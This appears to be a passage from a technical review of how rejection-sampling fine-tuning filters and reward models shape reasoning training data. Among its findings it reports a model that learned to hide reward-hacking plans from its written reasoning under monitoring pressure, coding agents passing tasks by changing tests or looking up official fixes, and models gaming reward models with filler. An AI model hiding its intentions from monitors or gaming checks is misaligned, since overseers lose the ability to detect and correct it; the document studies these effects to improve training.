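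A token limit acts as another length rule, though developers rarely list it among their filters. A response that reaches the limit breaks off without a final answer, so the checker rejects it. If solutions using the usual method always fit within the limit and those using an unusual method fit half the time, the unusual method loses about half its share of the data, and drawing more samples doesn't restore it. The log records the cut-off responses only as failed attempts. Developers can easily count the responses that hit the limit and sample those questions again with a higher one.

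Some of those responses will be endless loops, which would not finish even with more room. A repetition rule can catch them. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), on reasoning about images, rejects chains with excessive repetition or references to invalid points in the image. Repetition is a more ambiguous sign of a fault than an invalid reference, because a sound argument by cases may use nearly the same sentence for each case.

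### A filter that kept a third of the prompts

*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how many prompts passed a filter with several format rules. The model reads a user's viewing history and a list of candidate videos, all as short codes without any text. It writes a rationale and then names the ten best candidates in order. The researchers know of one candidate that the user engaged with.

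A 1.7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model each generated eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts, and at most one response per prompt was kept. It had to contain a rationale, close its reasoning, list ten different valid candidates, do more than copy the input order, and put the known video first. The smaller model produced an acceptable response for 1,940 prompts (32.33%), and the larger model for 1,912.

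Format probably explains little of this loss. Earlier fine-tuning had already stopped both models from reasoning endlessly and copying orders, and only 0.5% of their responses to test users lacked a valid list. The first-place requirement must account for most of the rejections, and it is harder to meet with more candidates. The last column of the table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of eight independent random rankings would pass, which is 1 − (1 − 1/N)⁸ for N candidates.

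| Candidates | Prompts | Kept, 1.7B model | Kept, 8B model | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 580 | 62% | 54% | 57% |
| 20 | 905 | 41% | 39% | 34% |
| 30 | 2,457 | 34% | 34% | 24% |
| 50 | 1,167 | 23% | 23% | 15% |
| 100 | 891 | 13% | 14% | 8% |

Random ranking would have kept about 24% of the prompts in the whole set, not far below the actual 32%. The comparison is rough because a model's eight responses to one prompt resemble each other, which lowers the number of prompts with a success. Still, many of the accepted rationales probably accompanied rankings that were correct by luck. The filter also discarded even sensible rationales whenever the ranking put the known video second.

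Training on the accepted responses did not help. Tang and colleagues give a ranking 1 point if the known video comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, down to 0.39 if it comes fifth, and 0 if it comes lower. The smaller model averaged 0.223 after RFT, compared with 0.225 before. The larger model's average fell from 0.237 to 0.211, and the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero.

RL from the same starting point raised the larger model's score to 0.277 when the reward gave partial credit for second to fifth place, but left it at 0.232 when only first place counted. For this task, the all-or-nothing rule seems to hurt performance more than the format rules do. An RFT filter that also accepted second or third place would be natural to try, although it would let through more lucky guesses.

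### How a calculation check removes a valid method

Yuan and colleagues rejected every path with an equation that failed in Python, which kept out solutions such as 3 × 12 = 38 and 38 − 8 = 28, where two errors cancel. Their rule would also reject this first-box solution: "12 − 8 = 5. No, 12 − 8 = 4. The other two boxes hold 2 × 12 = 24, and 4 + 24 = 28." The method is valid and the model has corrected its slip, but the text still contains a false equation. The rule would also reject a solution for a false remark that it never uses, such as that Lena gave away 8/36 = 25% of her pencils.

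The effect on the data depends on which solutions contain the slips. A model may well slip more often when it uses an unusual method. If half of the first-box solutions contain a corrected slip and the usual solutions contain none, the first-box share of the kept data drops from 4.4% to 2.3%, as it did when the checker rejected "28 pencils".

Even if slips are equally likely in every equation, the check rejects long solutions more often than short ones. Suppose each equation has a 5% chance of a harmless slip. A solution with two equations then passes the check 90% of the time, one with ten equations 60% of the time, and one with twenty equations 36% of the time. The check therefore cuts the ratio of twenty-equation solutions to two-equation solutions by 60%, although both methods are valid.

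Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested a more tolerant filter over five rounds of RFT on GSM8K, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In addition to a correct answer, it requires a solution to pass three checks:

- At least 80% of the equations that the program can parse must be right.
- A named quantity must not change by more than half between mentions that are more than two steps apart.
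- Values must make sense, so a number of people cannot be negative or fractional.

The 80% threshold is stricter for short solutions than for long ones. A solution with four equations or fewer fails if even one is wrong, since three correct out of four is only 75%. The self-correcting first-box solution has four equations and fails, but it would pass with one more correct equation. A five-equation solution would pass even if its only false equation were the one the rest of the solution depends on.

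In the first round, the model wrote 59,784 solutions, of which 46,836 had the right answer. The three checks removed 34% of these. Zhang calls the removed solutions lucky guesses, but some of them must have been sound. The arithmetic check tolerates a difference of only one millionth, so it counts 100 ÷ 3 = 33.33 as an error. The consistency check would flag a solution that starts with "remaining = 100" and correctly reaches "remaining = 20" four steps later.

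The pattern of failures also suggests that the removed solutions were not bad throughout. The arithmetic check failed 15.9% of the correct-answer solutions, the consistency check 12.8% and the check on values 8.2%. If the three checks were independent, about 33% of solutions would fail at least one, which is almost exactly the share that did. Thoroughly confused solutions would more often fail two or three checks together. Some real errors also got through, because about 22% of the solutions contained no equation the program could parse and so passed the arithmetic check automatically.

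Even so, the stricter filter produced the better model. After one round, that model scored 84.2% on the GSM8K test questions, slightly below the 84.8% for the model filtered on answers alone. After five rounds it had reached 91.0%, while the answer-filtered model had peaked at 86.6% and slipped to 85.8%. On 500 MATH problems, which neither run used for training, both models started at 45.5%; the one with the stricter filter reached 51.2% and the other 46.2%.

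Losing a third of the correct solutions did little harm here because about four per question remained. It would matter more on hard questions with only one or two correct solutions. The results also come from a single small model that reasons at length but was limited to 1,536 tokens per training solution and 2,048 per test answer, so part of the improvement under both filters may come from learning to finish within the limit. Test accuracy with greedy decoding also doesn't measure whether the remaining solutions still covered the less common methods.

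### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

The case for checking steps depends on how often solutions with correct answers contain bad reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after RL that rewarded only the final answer. Four annotators read solutions with correct answers on four mathematics tests and sorted the flaws into six kinds.

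| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct result after confused steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
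| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws would not all do the same damage in training data. Cancelling the sixes is an invalid method, and a model that learns it will get other fractions wrong. If a solution doesn't check that x is not zero, one more line would fix it. The irrelevant errors, 15 of the 131 flaws, are harmless, like the slip in the pencil example.

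To examine miracle steps more closely, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and searched its 64 most probable answers for the right one. They found it for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. They think the model had memorised many of these answers in pre-training, though they acknowledge that clues in the questions or lucky guesses could also contribute. If they are right, open-ended questions protect less against unearned answers than they seem to, because a model can remember an answer it would rarely guess, such as a particular number between 0 and 999.

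Four stronger models also reasoned invalidly on some of 32 questions, chosen because every correct answer from the small model had rested on invalid reasoning. GPT-5 did so in 4 of 29 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These rates, from 14% to 48%, do not estimate how much of an ordinary RFT dataset is unsound, because the questions were chosen to provoke the fault and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

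In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read Llama and Qwen-Math models' solutions to MATH, AIME and olympiad problems. These annotators checked each step for jumps in reasoning, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. One Llama model listed seven planned steps, carried out none of them, and then stated the correct answer, 245.

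Invalid reasoning was more frequent on the harder tests. On AIME, it was also more frequent in general models than in mathematical ones. Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model even had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Choosing the best of more samples did not close the gap between accuracy measured by the answer checker and accuracy after human review. A developer who samples hard questions heavily can therefore expect a larger share of unsound solutions to those questions than in the rest of the data.

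People do not always agree on which errors should disqualify a solution. Wang and colleagues allowed their annotators to ignore minor mistakes that leave the answer unchanged. Yet one of their published examples of a false positive is a solution that needs the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model reaches this sum by a standard derivation, miscalculates it as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847, and still correctly takes 3. A filter trained on this label would learn to reject a valid method because of an arithmetic error that did not affect the answer.

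### Programs, process reward models and critics

A program can reliably recompute equations, but it can't detect most of the flaws in the table above. The division by x is correct arithmetic, and so is everything that follows from an unjustified assumption. Catching those flaws takes a model that reads the reasoning, such as a process reward model, which scores each step, or a language model critic, which judges the whole solution.

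Mang and colleagues compared how well three models spot invalid reasoning. They report each model's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged solutions that are really flawed) and recall (the share of flawed solutions that the model flags). A perfect score is 1.

| Checker | F1 |
|---|---|
| Process reward model (ReasonFlux-PRM-7B) | 0.38 |
| Critic (Qwen3-4B) with the kinds of flaw listed in its prompt | 0.55 |
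| Trained 4B grader with a list of criteria for each problem | 0.69 |

The process reward model and the trained grader both used thresholds chosen to give their best results. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with experts much more closely, with an F1 of about 0.90 in a separate evaluation, so the critic's size seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues found the earlier GPT-4o unsatisfactory for the same task.

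To see what a score of 0.69 could mean for a dataset, suppose that 20 of 100 correct-answer solutions have invalid reasoning, and that the checker's precision and recall are both 0.69. The checker flags 20 solutions, of which about 14 are invalid and 6 are sound. Removing them cuts the invalid share from 20% to 8% but also discards 8% of the sound solutions. That is worthwhile if the six are a random selection. But if the checker flagged them because their method was unfamiliar, the batch may lose every example of that method.

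The list of criteria is meant to prevent this. Gemini writes one for each problem, with instructions to accept any valid approach, not only the reference solution's. By contrast, DeepSeek's prompt for judging answers that rules could not handle defines a correct response as one that agrees with the reference "in both reasoning process and final conclusion". This wording makes little difference when the reference is only a final answer, but when it is a worked solution, a critic that followed the prompt literally would reject every other approach. Mang and colleagues also warn that a grader that stays fixed while the model improves may undervalue new but valid reasoning.

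When Mang and colleagues used the trained grader as the reward in RL, the model's pass@1024 on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, counting only solutions whose reasoning Gemini judged valid. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. They think this increase occurred because the model wrote out more of its steps. A filter that rejects solutions for any error would therefore be more likely to reject those that show their reasoning most fully.

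Critics are also worse at finding the faulty step than at judging the whole solution. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on a benchmark of solutions with planted errors. The models judged between 70% and 82% of the steps correctly and found the first error in 58% to 66% of cases. Telling them the correct final answer did not consistently help. A checker's mistakes add up over the steps of a solution, just as harmless slips do. If one flag were enough to reject a solution, a checker that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps would reject 64% of sound twenty-step solutions.

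Ling and colleagues propose using agreement between samples instead. Their method draws five solutions, removes the steps whose wording has least in common with the rest, and writes a new solution from the remaining steps. It assumes that errors tend to appear in only one sample while correct steps recur, and it raised accuracy on tests of logic and mathematics. But the steps of an unusual solution also appear in only one sample. If one of five solutions to the pencil problem starts with the first box, the method can't distinguish its correct step, 12 − 8 = 4, from a mistake.

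A more promising way to keep such paths is to separate finding an error from deciding whether it matters. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) trains a validator model to judge whether an alleged error in a proof justifies rejecting it. Of the 1,687 training examples, 903 are objections to valid proofs, which the validator must learn to dismiss. An objection to a flawed proof counted as serious only if at least three of five votes were for "substantial". Such a validator could detect both that "12 − 8 = 5" is false and that the next sentence replaces it. The paper applies the method to proofs, where no answer checker exists, but the distinction suits RFT equally well.

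### Masking faulty turns in successful runs

Rejecting a whole response for one faulty step becomes impractical when the response is very long. A software agent works in turns, and in each turn the model writes a command and reads the result. If 5% of turns contain a malformed command, only about one in twenty 60-turn runs will have none.

Loss masking keeps a run that contains faulty turns but excludes those turns from the training loss. The loss becomes −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where mₜ is 0 for the tokens of a faulty turn and 1 for the model's other tokens. The faulty turn stays in the context, followed by the error message it caused, so the model learns how to respond to such an error, but training does not make the error itself more likely.

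Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used masking in an RFT stage before RL. Their model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, often wrote commands in the wrong format. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 programming tasks and kept the 6,548 runs (about 9%) whose code passed the tests. They then fine-tuned the model on these runs once, masking every turn that had triggered a formatting error. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 11.4% to 20.5%. This gain combines the effects of selecting successful runs and masking errors, so it does not show how much the masking added.

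In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured that separately. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on runs by a much larger teacher. To find the turns to mask, they searched each command's output for error messages, but they made an exception for errors that arise when the agent reproduces a bug or runs a test file. Those errors are often useful to an engineer, and masking those turns would have removed the teacher's diagnostic work from the training signal.

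| Model and order of training tasks | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, mixed | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| 8B, easy to hard | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| 32B, mixed | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| 32B, easy to hard | 50.4% | 52.6% |

The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved. Masking added between 2.0 and 3.0 points in every comparison. Results can vary enough between training runs that any one of these differences could be chance. Four in the same direction are better evidence, even though the runs share a dataset and a test.

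Tao and colleagues did reject some low-quality successful runs, such as those that passed by changing the tests. Removing about 500 of 14,600 runs raised the smaller model's score from 40.4% to 41.0%. Masking would have been unsuitable for runs that changed the tests, because their success was false. Tao and colleagues also repaired some faults during sampling. When the teacher's command to view a file specified lines beyond its end, a program corrected the range. Such repairs shortened the average run from 66.6 turns to 62.5.

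The same approach would fit mathematics. A developer could keep the method in the data by masking "12 − 8 = 5" and training on the rest of the first-box solution. This requires a check that can locate the fault, and one exists for arithmetic. To locate a gap in the logic, the developer would have to rely on a critic, which has the error rates given above. Masking a whole turn or sentence discards any good idea it contains along with the bad command or sum.

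### Selecting on what the reasoning says

Every check on intermediate steps uses the written reasoning as a guide to how the model reached its answer. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that this reasoning is only suggestive evidence, because a chain of thought may leave out what led to the answer. Rules about what the reasoning may mention can make it an even less accurate guide.

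Before RFT, Tang and colleagues trained their recommender on rationales from a teacher model that had been given the user's choice of video. They prompted the teacher to write as if judging independently and never to refer to the answer it had been given. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* likewise removes reasoning chains that comment on the annotation process. Such rules are practical because the trained model will have no answer key or annotators to refer to. But they also make the text look like reasoning that led to the answer, whether or not it did.

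Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe a more serious case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During RL on programming tasks, they deliberately penalised a model when its written reasoning included a plan to take a shortcut instead of solving the task. With enough of this training, the model still took shortcuts, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan. They therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

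RFT has no penalties, but a filter can have a similar effect. Suppose that 20 of 100 accepted solutions use a shortcut, and that 15 of those 20 mention it. A rule that rejects any solution mentioning a shortcut leaves 85 solutions, five of which still use one. The share of solutions with shortcuts falls from 20% to about 6%, but the five that remain all show a model using a shortcut without mentioning it, so a later check that reads the reasoning will not find them.

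It is safer to remove the shortcut itself. Tao and colleagues noticed that their teacher model sometimes looked up the official fix in the code repository's history. They deleted the parts of the history that could reveal the answer and reran the tasks. In a sample of 100 tasks, the share of valid runs fell from 31% to 30%.

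## Choosing solutions with a reward model

Reward models are useful when a task has no reference answer, or when a question has more correct solutions than the developer wants to keep. The developer still has to decide how to use the scores to select data, and that choice can matter as much as the quality of the reward model.

### Three ways to select by score

- A threshold keeps every solution that scores above a fixed value.
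- Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N solutions to each question.
- Selection across questions pools all solutions and keeps the highest-scoring ones overall.

Selecting the highest-scoring solutions across all questions is equivalent to setting a threshold after seeing the scores, and it can bring back the bias towards easy questions. Suppose a developer has used the Uniform rule to collect 40 correct solutions to the pencil problem and 40 to the harder question, but wants to keep only 40 in total. The scores are spread evenly from 0.7 to 1.0 for the pencil problem and from 0.5 to 0.8 for the harder question. The best 40 solutions are those that score above 0.75, and about 33 of them are for the pencil problem and 7 for the harder question. The harder question's share falls from 50% to 17%, even though all its solutions are correct. Keeping the best 20 for each question would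 leave its share at 50%.

Scores can differ between questions for reasons unrelated to quality. Some reward models estimate the chance that a solution is correct, and their estimates may be less confident on hard questions. Others learn from people's choices between two responses to the same question. In the usual training formula, the probability that people prefer response a to response b is 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the score. Adding 5 to every score on one question leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training doesn't determine whether a score of 0.6 means the same on two questions. Dong and colleagues give this as a reason for ranking the responses to each question separately in RAFT.

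### The distribution that best-of-N produces

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that best-of-N selects a given solution y. Let F(y) be the probability that a random sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Assume that no two different solutions have the same score. The winner is y exactly when all N samples score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself. The probability of this is

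b(y) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ.

Only the order of the scores enters this formula, so a solution that always scores 0.001 below the best one has the same chance of selection as one that always scores 10 below it. Dong and colleagues consider this an advantage because a method based on ranks does not depend on the scale of the reward. The drawback is that the method ignores how strong each preference is.

The standard bound on the distance between the selected distribution b and the original model p is

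D(b ‖ p) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

To derive the formula, suppose there are very many solutions, each with a tiny probability. Let u be the share of all samples that score lower than a given solution. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, its density is N · uᴺ⁻¹, because the other N − 1 samples must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N samples, which is log N + (N − 1) · E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/N for these samples, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

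Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. The true divergence is smaller when some solutions are likely enough to appear more than once among the N samples, because there are then fewer distinct solutions to choose from.

The bound is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. By this measure, best-of-4 changes the distribution much less than a perfect checker does on a question with a 10% pass rate, where the shift is 2.3.

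### How an unusual path disappears

Suppose every sample on some question is correct, 10% of samples use an unusual path, and the reward model always scores this path below the common one. A correctness filter keeps every sample, so the unusual path stays at 10%. Best-of-4 selects it only if all four samples use it, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. In a training set of 7,473 such questions, the size of GSM8K's, choosing a correct solution at random for each question would select the unusual path about 747 times. Best-of-4 would select it less than once on average, with a 47% chance of never selecting it.

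Despite this loss, the divergence is only about 0.10, and it cannot rise above 0.11 however large N becomes. The formula weights each path by its probability after selection, so a path that has almost vanished contributes almost nothing. A developer who monitors only the divergence from the original model would see little sign of the loss.

Real scores are rarely so one-sided. The table shows the unusual path's share of the selected solutions under four assumptions. In the second case, the common path's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the unusual path's from −0.5 to 0.5, so an unusual solution outscores a common one one time in eight.

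| N | Always scores lower | Wins one comparison in eight | Same scores as the common path | Always scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.3% | 10% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 10% | 34% |
| 16 | almost 0 | 0.0007% | 10% | 81% |

Drawing more samples makes an unusual path more likely to appear in the data at least once with an answer checker, but less likely with best-of-N if the path tends to score lower. Keeping the two best of four solutions instead of one helps only a little, raising the path's share in the first case from 0.01% to about 0.2%. Best-of-N can also favour unusual paths, as the last column shows, but only if the reward model happens to score them higher.

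Repeating the process makes the selection stricter. If the model fits the selected data exactly, two rounds of best-of-4 have the same effect as one round of best-of-16, because raising F to the fourth power twice gives F¹⁶. Dong and colleagues repeat RAFT until the reward stops rising. They describe the ideal final model as one that always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Such a model would never use a second method for the same prompt.

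They also offer an optional correction, which ranks responses by r − β · log(p_now/p_start), where p_now and p_start are the response's probabilities under the current and original models. This subtracts points from responses that training has made more likely and adds points to those it has made less likely. In the first round the two models are identical, so the correction has no effect. After one exact round of best-of-4, the unusual path has fallen from 10% to 0.01% and gains 6.9β points. That may be enough for it to outrank the common path, but by then only about one question in 2,500 has an unusual solution among its four samples.

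### What reward models favour

Whether this happens in practice depends on which solution reward models prefer when both are correct. Their best-known bias is toward length. *RRM* (2024) explains how this bias can arise. If 80% of preferred responses are also the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy on its training data just by counting tokens. It can't learn from such data whether people liked the length or something else about the responses.

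Tone also affects reward models' scores. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight open reward models pairs of responses, one good and one altered to exploit a possible weakness. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of alteration. When the alteration removed hedging, one model scored the good response higher in only 21.4% of pairs and another in 40.0%, both worse than chance. In a mathematical solution, the hedge may be a necessary condition, such as "provided that x is not zero".

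Process reward models seem less sensitive to wording. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. They had GPT-4o rewrite solutions without changing the mathematics, then compared the scores of the original and rewritten versions on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the solution or question | Average change in score, Qwen | Average change in score, Skywork |
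|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first three changes should not affect the score, and they barely changed it. An unfounded assumption should lower it sharply, but Skywork's score fell by only 0.15 on average.

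Small effects of wording on the score are harmless if the developer sets a threshold far below the scores of most correct solutions. They matter more in best-of-N selection. If two correct solutions score 0.95 and 0.94, a shift of 0.02 from different wording can change which one enters the data.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, also found that removing the question changed scores little, while changing numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed them a lot. They conclude that reward models mainly score solutions on coherence and familiar patterns, and may be better at ranking responses than at verifying logic. This gives some reason to expect lower scores for a valid solution whose steps come in an unfamiliar order. But these experiments changed the wording, completeness or validity of solutions, not the method, so they do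 not show how often an unusual method scores lower than a common one. A developer can find out by grouping the correct solutions to each question by method and comparing the average scores.

### What happened when a model trained on the scores

Training can turn a weak preference for certain phrases into a strong habit. Tiwari and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork's reward model as the only reward for an RL run on AIME 2024 competition problems. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

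They then tested the trained model on problems from AIME 2025. Its solutions scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.246 before training. When GPT-4o rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. About 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395) therefore seems to have come from style.

The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it is not evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero. Tiwari and colleagues describe the trained model's solutions as elaborate but flawed. They do not report how rephrasing affects the untrained model's solutions under the same reward model, so part of the drop may come from rephrasing itself. The changes in the table above are tiny, so this effect is unlikely to be large.

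In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues searched for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Appending 100 such tokens raised the 1.5-billion-parameter reward model's average score on eight solutions to unseen problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which suggests that the style consisted largely of these. The 7-billion-parameter version's average score rose by only 0.06.

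With Qwen's reward model, the RL run failed in a different way. Each solution received the score of its weakest step, and the trained model learned to write only a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. That sentence contained no mathematics, so it had no mistakes to lower its score. Scoring by the weakest step also puts long solutions at a disadvantage in best-of-N selection, because each further step is another chance of a low score.

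RFT optimizes less strongly against the reward model than RL does. Best-of-4 can only choose among solutions that the current model writes, and few of those will be empty promises. But it still selects the more polished of two equally sound solutions. Repeating it for many rounds brings training closer to the conditions of the RL experiment.

### How many correct solutions a threshold rejects

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested three reward models as pass-or-fail filters. For mathematics, they set aside about 1,500 GSM8K questions and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. For programming, they inserted bugs into code. They counted a positive score as acceptance and a negative score as rejection.

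AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model from Nvidia, rejected 39.2% of the correct responses and accepted 2.0% of the wrong ones. The last two columns of the table apply each model's error rates to an easy and a hard question.

| Reward model and task | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted | Wrong share of accepted solutions, pass rate 90% | Wrong share of accepted solutions, pass rate 10% |
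|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 23% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, mathematics | 32.4% | 21.6% | 3% | 74% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, programming | 23.3% | 53% | 7% | 86% |

AceMath is the best filter of the three because of its low rate of false positives, even though it discards many correct solutions. Still, nearly a quarter of the solutions it accepts for the hard question would be wrong. In mathematics, the common rule-based checkers have lower rates of both false positives and false negatives.

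The 39.2% depends on the threshold and on the responses tested. Zero is an arbitrary threshold for scores learned from comparisons, and a lower one would accept more correct responses but also more wrong ones. The correct responses seem to be GSM8K's own answers rather than a model's samples, so some may have been rejected for their unfamiliar style. The wrong responses contained artificial errors, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. Before using a threshold, a developer should therefore measure how often it rejects correct solutions and accepts wrong ones, using samples from the model that will write the training data.

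As with answer checkers, the distortion in the data depends not only on the rate of rejections but also on whether they cluster on particular questions or methods. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated one pair of error rates for all questions, so their results cannot show whether the rejections cluster.

### When a reward model is still the better choice

Translation, advice and most writing have no reference answer to check against, so the realistic alternative to scoring solutions is not selecting them at all. In *Fin-PRM* (2025), fine-tuning a model on randomly chosen solutions to financial questions lowered its accuracy from 45.3% to 43.8%. Fine-tuning on solutions chosen by a process reward model raised accuracy above 45.3% in every case, even when the reward model was built for mathematics instead of finance.

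Scores can also help a developer choose the most useful of a stronger teacher's long chains of thought for training a smaller model. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) was designed for this, and combines scores for individual steps with a score for the whole solution. But a version of it did poorly at spotting invalid reasoning in the comparison by Mang and colleagues, so a high score does not guarantee that the steps are sound.

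The effect of biases also depends on the task. If users of a translation system all want the same clear style, losing other styles may be an improvement. But a model that loses a method of solving equations may fail on another question that requires it.

### Checking correctness first

Another weakness of best-of-N, when a reward model is the only filter, is that it keeps a solution to every question, even if all N are wrong. With N = 4 and a pass rate of 10%, all four solutions are wrong on about two thirds of questions. If a reference answer exists, it is safer to check correctness first and use the reward model's score only to choose among the solutions that pass.

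*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* follows this order. Its first check depends on the type of answer. A multiple-choice answer must match the reference exactly, while a box drawn around an object gets partial credit for overlapping the reference box and must reach a threshold set for that task. A language model judges only open-ended answers and those that the rules cannot parse. The critic of the reasoning and the comparison between samples come after this check, so good writing cannot get a wrong answer selected.

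Once the check has removed the wrong answers, though, the score ranks only correct solutions, and its biases toward certain styles and familiar methods have more influence on the result. One experiment suggests that ranking can still be useful. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* sampled five chains of thought for each case and measured how much each one raised the probability of the item the user actually chose next. About 94% of the chains raised it and so passed the filter.

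The experiment compared three ways of keeping one chain per case. After the same RL stage, the correct item came first in 2.41% of test cases with a random chain, 2.48% with the first chain that passed, and 4.43% with the chain that most raised the correct item's probability. Almost all of the gain came from ranking the chains. But the ranking score measured how much a chain helped predict the known answer, whereas a reward model would score the text itself. The experiment also used only one dataset and did not test keeping several chains per case.

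Developers can use a score but give it less influence over which solutions they keep. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the unusual path makes up 10% of the correct solutions and always scores lower than the common one.

| Selection among correct solutions | Share of the unusual path |
|---|---|
| Choose at random | 10% |
| Drop the lowest-scoring 5% | 5.3% |
| Accept each with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), with a score gap equal to α | 3.9% |
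| Keep the best of four | 0.01% |

Dropping a few of the lowest-scoring solutions removes obvious rambling and limits any path's loss to 5% of all correct solutions, though a path that makes up only 4% of them could still vanish. The exponential rule takes the size of the gap into account. If the gap were only a tenth of α, a lower-scoring path with a 10% share would keep 9.1%, whereas best-of-4 would still reduce it to 0.01%. But α has to suit the scale of the scores, which may differ between questions.

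To test whether the reward model's score helps, Lambert recommends pairing each run that selects solutions by reward with a control run that selects the same number at random. If the first run does no better, the reward model or the samples provide no useful signal on those questions. If a checker filters the solutions first, the control should draw only from the correct ones. Otherwise the comparison will include the benefit of removing wrong answers, which the checker already does.

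## Collecting several different correct solutions to each question

A selection rule can keep only reasoning paths that appear in the samples, and drawing more samples mostly produces the same few again. To get more variety, developers have raised the sampling temperature, pooled solutions from several models, added random noise to the input, and asked the model to list approaches before solving the problem. Listing approaches first has helped most on hard problems, though it is not clear how much of the gain comes from variety.

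### Many correct solutions, few paths

Yuan and colleagues drew 100 samples per question. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 53.3 correct solutions per question, which followed only 5.25 distinct paths. The 33-billion-parameter model averaged more correct solutions, 88.7, but only 2.78 distinct paths.

| Samples per question | Distinct paths, 7B | Distinct paths, 33B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
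| 3 | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 1.46 |
| 25 | 2.93 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 3.94 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 5.25 | 2.78 |

A single sample cannot contain more than one path, so these counts probably include the human-written solution.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger model's lack of variety to overfitting, because the model had memorised the human solutions to these questions well. A model can therefore improve on its training questions even as it becomes less able to produce new reasoning paths for them.

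### What the duplicate rule counts as different

To count paths, Yuan and colleagues extract the equations from each solution, remove the spaces and join the equations into one string. They treat two solutions with identical strings as duplicates and keep the one whose wording differs more from the other solutions already kept, measured by edit distance (the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one text into another).

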